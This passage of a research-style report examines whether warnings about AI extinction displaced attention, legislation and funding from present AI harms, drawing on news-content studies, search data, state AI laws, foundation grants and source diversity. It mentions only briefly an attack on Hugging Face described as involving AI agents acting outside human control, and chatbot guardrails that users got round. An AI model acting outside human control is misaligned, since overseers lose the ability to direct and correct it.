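
Existential risk, which covers extinction and loss of control, came fifth of six categories. The two largest categories appeared four and seven times as often, but each combines several concerns, so the table makes the gap look wider than it was. Discrimination and bias by themselves appeared in 13.0% of the articles that reported a negative effect, nearly twice as often as existential risk, and privacy appeared in 13.6%. Economic risks appeared in 25.3%, so the fear of lost jobs had returned to the news after its absence in 2021 and 2022.

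The "societal" category includes both damage that had already happened and predictions, such as that AI might take over jobs or invent financial products too complicated for anybody to understand. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press cared more about tangible, present risks than about the dangers to humanity that public figures stress. Extinction was clearly a minor subject in their figures, but the claim about present risks has weaker support because they didn't count how many of the other articles were about actual harm.

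Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 effects by hand, with very consistent results (alpha = 0.97). GPT-4o did much worse, and Allaham and colleagues dropped six of their twelve original categories because the model missed too many cases. The ranking therefore leaves out technical failures and the concentration of power, among other things. In some of the categories they kept, only a little over 60% of the model's labels matched the human ones, although many of the labels that didn't match were plausible alternatives.

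The categories ranked in much the same order in every region covered. Existential risk reached 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and was lowest in Africa. All the articles were in English, which may explain some of the similarity, and none came from Latin America.

### Six countries, left and right

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a different set of categories to compare the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The sample was 12,385 articles from 105 outlets, each reporting at least one negative effect. Because the same researchers took articles from the same source and months as in the larger study, the paper doesn't independently confirm that study's findings, but it does show how much the choice of categories affects the results.

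This list, borrowed from a catalogue of AI risks at MIT, had no category for existential risk. Extinction came under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbots that give bad answers. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, while existential risk appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles in the 27-country study. Both figures describe largely the same journalism, but a campaigner could quote the first to show that the press is preoccupied with dangerous AI, or the second to show that it hardly notices.

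The risks covered most often differed between countries. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common subject in South Africa (44.6% of articles) and the United States (37.3%). Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, was the most common in the other four countries, and reached 38.6% in Australia. Discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% of articles in India to 25.9% in Israel.

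For the United States, Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. These are the shares for the outlets it placed furthest to each side:

| Risk | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |

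On these figures, the right-wing press reported discrimination more than the left-wing press did, which is surprising after Republicans' efforts to remove fairness from federal policy. But the two sides meant different victims. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant because a face-recognition program had matched her to a carjacking suspect. Right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini picturing the American founders as people of colour, and about chatbots that favoured leftists. Right-wing coverage of "malicious use" likewise included a government making AI "woke", while left-wing coverage included extremists spreading their views. A high count for bias can therefore include stories that disagree fundamentally about what the problem is, the kind of difference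 Entman's idea of framing describes.

Within the safety category, left-wing outlets tended to describe existing weaknesses, such as ChatGPT guardrails that users could easily get round, whereas right-wing outlets concentrated on the possibility that AI might destroy humanity or escape its control. The larger study found a similar difference across 27 countries, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing outlets. This coverage doesn't match later American polling, in which liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity by September 2026. However, only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from the outlets rated furthest right, and a few websites that publish often could account for much of the pattern.

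### Did extinction ever dominate the news?

Extinction did not dominate news coverage of AI risks over the whole period from 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o would have had to miss most of the articles on extinction to overturn that conclusion, but Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), an analysis of English and Spanish news, is consistent with this. Its six main narratives include business, surveillance and "AI versus human", but not extinction.

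An average over 34 months can hide a few weeks of heavy coverage of extinction. Suppose that 5% of the 16,312 articles appeared in one month and that 40% of these discussed existential risk. The overall figure would still be 7.2% if the share in the other months was about 5.5%. June 2023 might have been such a month, because the statement on extinction had just come out and political leaders were responding to it. Ryazanov and colleagues' data end just before that month, and the two larger studies report no monthly figures, so people who remember extinction dominating the news that summer may be right.

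Critics may also have been reading different publications from those the studies covered. Both large studies leave out most newspapers that charge for access, and Ryazanov and colleagues excluded the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for that reason. Officials, funders and researchers often read those newspapers. If extinction was more prominent there than on free websites, critics could be right about what influential people were reading but wrong about the news as a whole. Vicsek and colleagues found no such prominence in these newspapers in 2021 and 2022, but no comparable count exists for them after ChatGPT's release.

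Counting mentions also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a passing remark. An article on exam cheating that ends with one sentence about Hinton's fears may count as coverage of existential risk. The counts also don't distinguish articles that take the concern seriously from those that mock it, so the concern may well have become more acceptable between 2022 and 2024 while its share of articles barely changed.

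None of these studies covers September 2026, and the two large ones end almost two years before it. Extinction very probably took up a larger share of AI news that month than in 2022 to 2024, because the warnings had become news: someone resigned from Anthropic, the Security Council received a briefing, and a president called the whole thing a conspiracy. Nobody can tell from memory whether extinction got more coverage than jobs, fraud or data centres.

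Even a careful count of that month's coverage would depend on how the researchers classified the attack on Hugging Face, which was a break-in, a failure of containment and a case of AI agents acting outside human control. In the six-country study, it could fit under either misuse or system failures. In the 27-country study, it might have counted as an existential risk or as an operational failure. The researchers dropped the category for operational failures, so in that case the attack would have been left out of the ranking.

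## Did attention, laws and money move away from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings feared losing news coverage, public interest in their work, lawmakers' time and donors' money. During 2023 many people said confidently that talk of extinction was taking these away from present harms, and others said just as confidently that it wasn't. Hardly anyone on either side offered data. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) seems to have been the first attempt to check.

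Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, treated distraction from present harms as an open factual question. He examined government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a parallel with environmentalism, and thought each kind of evidence weak by itself. He published in December 2023, only nine months after the pause letter, so his findings are dated, but later records exist for several of his indicators.

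### The evidence in 2023

President Biden issued his executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, after seven months in which warnings of extinction had often made headlines. Grunewald reasoned that if the warnings had crowded out other concerns, the order would have neglected those concerns. It covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Some people in AI ethics criticised the order because it would be hard to enforce or paid too little attention to how companies build AI, but not for leaving out present harms. In Congress, members of both parties had introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference since June.

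This is good evidence that concern about extinction did not push everything else off the agenda. It is weaker evidence against a milder distraction, because officials can easily add another concern to an executive order, and legislators can introduce a bill with little effort. Officials face harder choices when deciding which rules to enforce first. Grunewald counted the Bletchley agenda as evidence for the critics, but only minor evidence, because an international summit naturally takes up dangers that cross borders.

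On Twitter, advocates of AI ethics seemed to gain followers faster from the spring of 2023. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender each had a sudden jump in followers. All three were publicly disputing the warnings, so some of the new followers may have been interested in the dispute rather than in bias. Many academics and activists have since left the platform, which makes later follower counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

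Foundations also kept funding AI ethics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, as Grunewald acknowledged, so these decisions might reflect priorities from before the pause letter.

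Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism was the least conclusive. People in AI safety sometimes say that campaigners for birds or fish don't accuse those who fear climate catastrophe of distracting the public. Grunewald doubted that this proved much, because he thought few environmentalists care only about present damage and those who do sometimes complain about the focus on climate change. They might have a case, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide but gets far less attention than climate change. Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, disagreed in an interview that Grunewald cited. He said that rich countries had taken up climate change after bringing air pollution under control, and that poor countries had never forgotten about air pollution. Even so, pollution might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about the climate.

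### Searches and their shared causes

Google searches let Grunewald attempt an estimate. He compared the months between ChatGPT's launch and the spring of 2023 with the months after that spring, and found more searches on copyright, AI ethics and algorithmic bias in the later period. But people were searching more for almost everything connected with AI, so a rise did not rule out distraction. He therefore used a simple causal model on data from January 2022 onwards:

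1. Interest in AI generally affects both interest in extinction and interest in, for example, bias. A new chatbot may send people looking for both.
2. Interest in extinction may also affect interest in bias directly. This is the effect he wanted to measure.
3. Other things affect each kind of interest too, but the model assumes that these influences are independent of one another.

If the assumptions hold, a researcher can compare periods with equal interest in AI generally but different levels of interest in extinction. Any remaining connection between interest in extinction and interest in bias is then the effect of one on the other.

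Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations, a unit for how far a figure typically strays from its average. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, the model's estimated change was −0.3 standard deviations for copyright (95% interval −0.4 to −0.1) and +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League (0.1 to 0.5). In a ranking of weeks by searches for the League, a rise of 0.3 would move a typical week from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and a fall of 0.3 would move it to about the 38th.

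Those were among the larger of his 14 estimates. For ten topics, the interval included zero, so the data did not show whether interest in extinction helped or hurt them. Of the other four, Bender and the League gained, while copyright and "AI ethics" lost, though "AI ethics" lost only 0.1. Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion that present harms had not suffered, but "AI ethics" was another by the same standard. He also warned that most searches on copyright have nothing to do with AI.

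When the same event raises searches on both AI bias and extinction, the increase can hide a real distraction from bias. Suppose a product launch alone would raise weekly searches on bias from 100 to 200, but news about extinction diverts 40 of them. Searches on bias still rise to 160 as searches on extinction rise, so the raw figures show no sign of the distraction. A researcher could find the missing 40 by comparing that week with another launch week that had the same interest in AI but little news about extinction.

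That correction can fail when launches differ in kind, as in these invented figures:

| Week | Searches on AI generally | On extinction | On copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| New chatbot | 2,000 | 200 | 150 |
| New image generator | 2,000 | 100 | 300 |

General interest in AI is the same in both launch weeks, so they would count as comparable in the model. The chatbot week has twice as many searches on extinction and half as many on copyright. Copyright searches were higher in the other week because the image generator alarmed more artists. Nobody gave up one worry for another, though the pattern looks like distraction. A similar coincidence might explain Grunewald's −0.3 for copyright, and one in the opposite direction might explain his +0.3 for the League.

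He tested the model on people known for warning about extinction, who should gain when interest in extinction rises. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gained 0.3 and Eliezer Yudkowsky 0.1, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lost 0.1. Oddly, Bender, who rejects the warnings, gained 0.4, much more than Yudkowsky. Reporters covering extinction may have gone to her for the opposing view, or the estimates may be mostly noise. Grunewald admitted that the model was not accurate and called the result weak evidence.

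In later search data, Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, so the data don't suggest that extinction came to dominate public interest. But legislators and donors can still focus on a subject that few people search for.

Grunewald came to think the dispute about distraction was unimportant. He argued that people would no longer need to have it if they agreed on how large the risks were. He was right that much of the dispute is about the size of the risks, but legislators and donors have to divide their time and money before anyone has settled that question.

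### The end of the executive order

Biden's AI order, Grunewald's main evidence on policy, lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 in the order "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which cancelled a long list of Biden's measures, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the requirement for leading companies to share safety test results with the government.

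Some effects of Biden's AI safety executive order continued after Trump rescinded it. Federal agencies had already finished much of the work on recommendations and reports. In IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, a policy director at a software industry group expected those documents to stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

Extinction warnings might also have hurt work on present harms by turning Republicans against an order that covered both. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of the order that "the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place", The Washington Times (2025) reported. ("Decels" are people accused of wanting to slow technology down.) Buolamwini had praised the same order. If many Republicans saw it as Gourley did, its rules on discrimination may have been lost partly because they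 were in the same document as rules on catastrophe. But the complaint in the Republican platform was about "Radical Leftwing ideas", which fits the discrimination rules much better than the safety tests. The discrimination rules could just as well have contributed to the loss of the safety tests.

### Which harms the states chose

Congress has passed very little on AI, far less than state legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only one federal law from 2023 to 2025 that affects private companies building or using AI. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent.

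In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state politics, counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, and the number that became law rose from 99 to 144. Other organisations use different definitions. Built In's *State AI Regulations* cites a count of 113 laws for 2024, while Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, counted 159 for 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, which included only laws with consequences for private companies, found 27 over three years. Comparing MultiState's 2024 figure with Brennen and colleagues' 2025 figure would suggest that the number of laws grew by 61%, but MultiState's own figures show growth of 45%.

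Deepfakes were by far the most common subject, accounting for 67 of the 144 laws in 2025 by MultiState's count. Another 27 laws, such as those that set up a study group, required nothing of anyone, and 22 applied only to government bodies. The remaining 28 placed specific duties on private companies, and two of those laws covered the safety of the most advanced models.

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted another 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 at the same point in 2025. The table combines Brennen's counts with MultiState's figure for deepfakes.

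| Harm | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 laws | Laws on sexual images from both parties, but no total |
| Companion chatbots, especially risks to children | 2 laws, in California and New York | 14 laws |
| Algorithmic discrimination across many uses | Dozens of bills, all of which failed | Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law |
| Health insurers' use of AI | No separate count | At least 6 laws |
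| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 laws, in California and New York | Whistleblower protection in Connecticut, and an Illinois bill awaiting enactment |

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Most of the 14 laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human and deal with dangers such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Eight came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. By Brennen's figures, chatbot laws rose from about 1% of AI laws in 2025 to 13% in the first half of 2026. Their number also rose, although the total number of AI laws was slightly lower than a year before.

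Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination weakened. A 2024 Colorado law required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination in education, employment and government services. Lawmakers postponed the law before it took effect and later narrowed it. Brennen described 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protections of this kind.

Legislators kept proposing such laws. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on automated decisions and other high-risk uses made up 11.7% of that year's AI bills, and bills on employment another 9.6%. Bills on frontier models made up 2.9%, with 5.4% in a separate category for AI safety. These shares suggest that legislators still gave more attention to fairness in automated decisions than to catastrophe, though the broadest proposals rarely became law. Deepfake bills passed much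 more often. According to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, governors had signed 68 of 301, or more than one in five, compared with about one in eight of all AI bills.

(The count depends heavily on the definition here too. The University of Florida's Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), a preliminary analysis, put only 64 bills under biometrics and deepfakes together.)

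Narrower rules on employment have advanced even as the broad ones failed. *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026), from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says that early laws mostly required employers to tell applicants when software helped to judge them. In 2026 states moved on to audits, reporting and duties to prevent discrimination. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes a general shift from laws that cover every industry to separate bills on particular harms. Job applicants may therefore gain some protection in states that would never pass a law like Colorado's original one, but people whom software misjudges in a less regulated field may get none.

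The explanations for this collapse have almost nothing to do with extinction. Brennen and colleagues attribute the turn away from algorithmic discrimination partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025, Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centre infrastructure. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards those subjects, though he expects child safety and data centres would have attracted plenty of attention anyway.

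A present harm can get more attention from lawmakers even when the number of laws barely rises, as happened with data centres. States had passed 28 data centre laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. For years, most such laws did little except grant tax breaks, but many of the new ones protect households from higher electricity prices or give states more control over construction.

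If any subject took legislators' time from discrimination, it was more likely harm to children than extinction. Only a handful of states introduced frontier bills in 2026, yet broad protection against discrimination failed across the country, including in states with no frontier bill. California's legislature evidently had time for both frontier AI and companion chatbots in the same session. The governor signed the state's frontier law on 29 September 2025 and a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation*.

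The two frontier laws were only about 1.4% of MultiState's total for 2025, but that share understates their importance, because a contested law on the largest AI companies takes more hearings and lobbying than another ban on sexual deepfakes. Illinois's bill would go further than either law by requiring outside audits. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar earlier efforts. Brennen and colleagues thought the federal campaign to stop states from regulating AI had spurred some Democratic states to pass strong rules, including New York's frontier law.

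Official documents don't divide neatly into present and existential concerns either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* used a language model to sort about 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover. Security weaknesses, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency came up most. The least covered risks included environmental harm, the concentration of power, the devaluation of human work and interactions among many AI agents, the kind of danger involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the documents are American federal proposals, and the researchers found that the model tended to mark risks as covered when the documents barely addressed them. The team chose the model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The project also gives no trend over time,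 so it can't show which risks lost attention.

### Where the money went

Grunewald's table of grants ended in 2023. Two Ford Foundation records, *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* and *General Support*, and one MacArthur Foundation record, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute), extend it to 2025. The grants run for different periods, so it is fairer to compare their yearly amounts than their totals.

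| Funder and recipient | Earlier grant | Per year | Grant in 2025 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $1.33M over 3 years (2023) | $0.44M | $0.71M over 2 years | $0.36M |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.10M over 2 years (2023) | $0.55M | $1.25M over 21 months | $0.71M |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00M over 2 years (2021) | $0.50M | $0.80M over 22 months | $0.44M |

One grant grew and two shrank, but their total stayed at about $1.5 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. Some grants overlap, and three are a tiny sample of what these foundations give. But the two organisations at the centre of the dispute did not lose their main supporters.

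Foundations also promised far more money for the wider field. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the programme's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. Security includes automated decisions about credit, and culture includes protecting artists' work from theft. The pledge is more than double the November 2023 one, but some of it may not be new money, because the foundations can count suitable grants from their own budgets.

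Grants have started slowly compared with the pledge. The shared fund awarded about $18 million in May 2026, including $500,000 to the AI Now Institute for policy research (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). The MacArthur Foundation is separately giving AI Now another $2 million for work on national security and AI, a subject people more often associate with AI safety (*$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*).

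Money for AI safety grew much faster. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, increased its grants for technical AI safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its total giving rose by more than half in the same year, to over $1 billion, so it did not necessarily have to cut funding for other causes.

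The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a survey of the main private funders, gives rough figures that add up to about $550 million for AI safety in 2025. That is more than five times the $100 million a year that Humanity AI would spend if it spread its money evenly, but the comparison leaves out what other donors, universities and civil rights groups spend on present harms. The *Bulletin* also includes the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, which covers AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

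The survey's guesses for 2026 add up to more than $1.7 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in a March letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time building new organisations that could use more money later. He also expected the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy. The boom that makes people fear extinction can therefore also make donors richer, so grants for work on extinction risks and on present harms can both rise, even if each takes money that the other would have received.

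Government spending is harder to compare, because budgets seldom separate work on present harms from work on extinction. The British government announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and in July 2025 the institute and its partners launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. But the institute also studies fraud and other criminal uses of AI, so its work covers present harms too. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Amazon promised up to $20 million in 2019 for research on fairness in AI. In April 2025 the foundation said it had ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation. Those cuts followed the administration's campaign against diversity programmes, and there is no sign that officials made the cuts to pay for work on extinction.

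### What would show displacement

Among donors who publish their grants, funding grew for both AI safety and AI ethics, but ethics now receives a much smaller share of the total. Safety funding displaced ethics funding only if some of the new safety money would otherwise have gone to ethics.

The warnings seem unlikely to have diverted established donors' money from present harms. Ford and MacArthur funded the organisations in Grunewald's table, while Coefficient Giving's other causes include malaria, farm animals and housing. The warnings could more plausibly have diverted money from new donors, since someone who has just become rich from AI shares may not have settled on a cause. A researcher could ask new donors which organisations they considered and what they would have funded without the warnings. Foundations' lists of rejected applications would be better evidence than donors' memories,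 if the foundations agreed to share them.

A researcher using search data would need an event that raised interest in extinction when no company had just launched a product. The pause letter of 2023 is a poor case because it came eight days after the release of GPT-4.

State legislatures may allow a fairer comparison, because all 50 face similar questions every year. In 2025, California and New York each passed laws on both catastrophic risk and companion chatbots. This seems to count against displacement, though both are large states under Democratic control, and such states may pass more AI laws of every kind. A more careful study would pair states of similar size and politics, where only one in each pair considered a frontier AI bill, and check whether bills on hiring software or deepfakes then failed more often in that state.

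## Who is heard on AI risk, and who is left out?

A concern can keep its funding and its place in the law after reporters and officials stop listening to the people who raised it. People who say they are left out of the debate on AI may mean any of three things. Suppose a program wrongly accuses a woman of benefit fraud. She is absent from the debate if no reporter speaks to her. She is present but discounted if a reporter quotes her and then accepts the agency's denial without checking it. She is prevented from speaking if the agency compensates her on condition that she never discusses the case.

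To show that a group is missing from the discussion of AI risk, researchers count the people whom reporters quote or hosts invite and compare the result with a baseline. If trade unionists made up 2% of the people quoted on AI, that would look low compared with the share of workers who belong to a union, but it might be normal for technology news. Counting can't show whether people who are quoted have their claims discounted, so researchers also have to read the articles and check whether reporters treat equally well-supported claims differently depending on who makes them. To prove that someone was prevented from speaking, researchers usually need a contract, an order or testimony about a threat. Silence alone is weak evidence, since people also keep quiet because they are busy or dislike publicity.

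### A few familiar academics

Ryazanov and colleagues misreported a finding from the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, by Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019). They wrote that the ten most cited AI scholars take up 70% of the media space in Britain and the United States, and that there is a bias against female experts, who make up 6% of the sample.

The researchers used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in Britain and in the United States. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for their names alongside terms related to AI, from September 1980 to September 2019. The ten scholars mentioned most in the press received 76.9% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while the ten most cited by other academics received only 7.5% and 3.6%.

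The press relied on very few scholars, but most of them were not the ones with the most influence on research. The percentages are shares of the mentions that went to these 300 people. Executives, politicians and campaigners without academic posts were not counted, so the percentages don't measure how much of the "media space" anyone had.

Ties to industry predicted mentions better than anything else the researchers measured. The 16% of scholars who had such ties received 64.8% of the mentions but 18.3% of the academic citations. Large companies employ press officers to get their work into the news, and one British technology journalist estimated that at least one email a day mentioned AI. But companies also recruit academics who are already famous, so some of these scholars may have been hired because they were well known.

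More than half of the scholars in each country had no mentions. Journalists' habits probably explain much of the concentration. Under deadline pressure, they go back to people who have given them good quotes before. Some admitted taking quotes from other outlets' articles, so an expert who appears once is likely to appear again. Researchers found that technology reporters in Canada also tended to interview the same pro-AI experts repeatedly, especially computer scientists (*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, The Conversation).

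Women made up 6% of the list of scholars (18 of 300) and received 6.7% of the news mentions, slightly more than their share of the list. The results differed greatly between the two countries. Eight American women received 11.4% of American mentions, while ten British women received 1.4% of British ones. With so few people, one or two well-known women could account for most of the American figure. The study shows that few women were among the most cited AI academics, but not that journalists in general made the gap worse.

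A newer study, *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026), counted all the people used as press sources on AI, not just academics. It examined 311 articles with AI in the headline, published in the Spanish newspapers *El País* and *El Mundo* from January to June 2025. Of the 529 people used as sources, 26.8% were women. That share is low, but it is close to the figure for news of all kinds, where UN Women (2025) reported that women make up only about a quarter of the people who appear.

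Men wrote 58.5% of the Spanish articles and women 15.1%. Assigning more stories to women would probably increase the share of female sources only slightly. In the figures from UN Women, 29% of the people in women's stories were women, compared with 24% in men's. But women's share of the people quoted in Australian science news rose from 20% in earlier studies to 45% in 2018–22, according to the Australian National University's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026).

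### Companies, charities and trade unions

Academics are a minority of the people quoted on AI. In Brennen and Nielsen's *Industry-led debate*, an earlier study of British coverage, 33% of sources came from industry and 17% from academia. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people the *New York Times* quoted on AI from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5% of the people the newspaper mentioned came from civil society organisations. The two studies covered different countries and newspapers, so industry's share did not necessarily double between them. Barakat doesn't state how many articles she examined, so it is hard to know how much a few long profiles of executives might have affected the result.

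The largest count covers organisations rather than people. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026, *Supplementary Materials for 'Echoes of influence'*) used a language model to find every organisation mentioned in 37,954 articles on AI, published between 2018 and 2024 in two leading newspapers in each of four countries. The table shows the percentage of articles that mentioned at least one organisation of each type.

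| Type of organisation | Italy | Spain | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 85.7% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 92.4% |
| Academic and research institutions | 47.7% | 45.5% | 48.7% | 59.7% |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 24.1% | 26.7% | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| Trade unions | 2.2% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 5.3% |

The figures for companies overstate how often companies are quoted. An article that criticises ChatGPT will probably mention OpenAI, whether or not the reporter interviewed anyone there. The figures for unions are a better guide, because newspapers have little reason to mention a union except to report what it says or does. Fear for jobs and other economic risks appeared in roughly a tenth of all AI articles in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study. That study used a different set of outlets, but the contrast with the union figures suggests that newspapers often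 discuss the threat to workers without mentioning their unions. Editors have some choice in whether to include unions. *The Guardian* mentioned them in 9.7% of its articles and *The Times* in 2.7%, a wider gap than the one between Britain and Italy.

García-García and colleagues also had the model label each mention as positive, neutral or negative. In all eight newspapers, the balance was more favourable for NGOs and academic institutions than for businesses. Unions fared worse, with mentions that were negative on balance in *El Mundo*, *The Times* and *La Repubblica*. The result for NGOs is some evidence that reporters don't treat them with contempt when they include them. But the labels measure friendliness towards an organisation rather than trust in what its staff know, and a reporter can admire a charity while relying on a company's engineers to explain what a system does.

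*Media representation of AI in Italy* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026) examined 563 articles published in four Italian newspapers between May and mid-August 2024. It reported that more radical voices from civil society were completely missing, as were the people whom AI had harmed. The larger study found that two of the same newspapers, *Corriere della Sera* and *La Repubblica*, mentioned NGOs in about a quarter of their AI articles. Both findings could be right, because a newspaper can mention Amnesty International without giving its view, and many NGOs are not radical. However, Carrer and Chiusi's summary gives no count of sources, and their publisher, the Hermes Center, campaigns for digital rights and so belongs to the group whose absence they report.

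None of these studies can show whether AI ethics or AI safety is heard more, because they classify people by employer or sex rather than by the risks they worry about. The Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for AI Safety focus on different risks, but both are non-profit organisations. A company employee may warn about extinction, deny the risk or talk only about sales. The counts do support the complaint that companies take up much of the news coverage and that workers and affected people seldom appear.

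### When only developers speak

Favourable articles tend to quote different sources from less favourable ones. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the sources in each of 208 American articles had a stake in the AI product discussed. Among those with a stake, they included university researchers describing their own inventions, since these researchers may be looking for funding or be attached to their work.

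Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% stressed benefits. The share was 46% among articles that also quoted others, and 12% among those in which nobody with a stake appeared. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which stressed costs. Politicians and officials also tended to appear in critical articles.

These figures don't prove that adding a critic makes an article more critical. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, and one investigating a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer, but both chose the subject before the sources. Reporters can also disagree with their only source. In the *New York Times*, 38% of articles that quoted only people with a stake still stressed costs, because the journalists supplied their own criticism. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the figure was 7%.

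Leaders and experts seem to have become more prominent in news coverage of AI after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues infer this because words for making statements and words for positions of power, such as "CEO", became more common in sentences about AI. They did not count the people quoted, and some of the increase in statement words came from reporters writing that ChatGPT had "said" or "claimed" something. More attention to leaders is plausible, since heads of government and company executives were making news about AI in early 2023, but the study can't show whom they replaced, if anyone.

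### Guest lists

Summit hosts can include fewer people than newspapers can, and their choices are easier to check. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the UK government's representative, Matt Clifford, announced that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. If each of the 28 participating countries and the European Union had sent one person, 71 places would have remained for companies, universities and campaign groups.

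On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the AI Summit in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories' main objections were that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been "marginalised", and that the agenda gave too much weight to speculative risks and too little to current ones (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023).

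The signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", as quoted in the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, but did not claim that the government had excluded it altogether. The government's published list of participants supports this description. It included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both work on present harms, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. But it included no trade union, although AI's effect on jobs was already a common public worry. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, signed the letter and also had a place at the summit, so not every signatory was objecting to its own exclusion.

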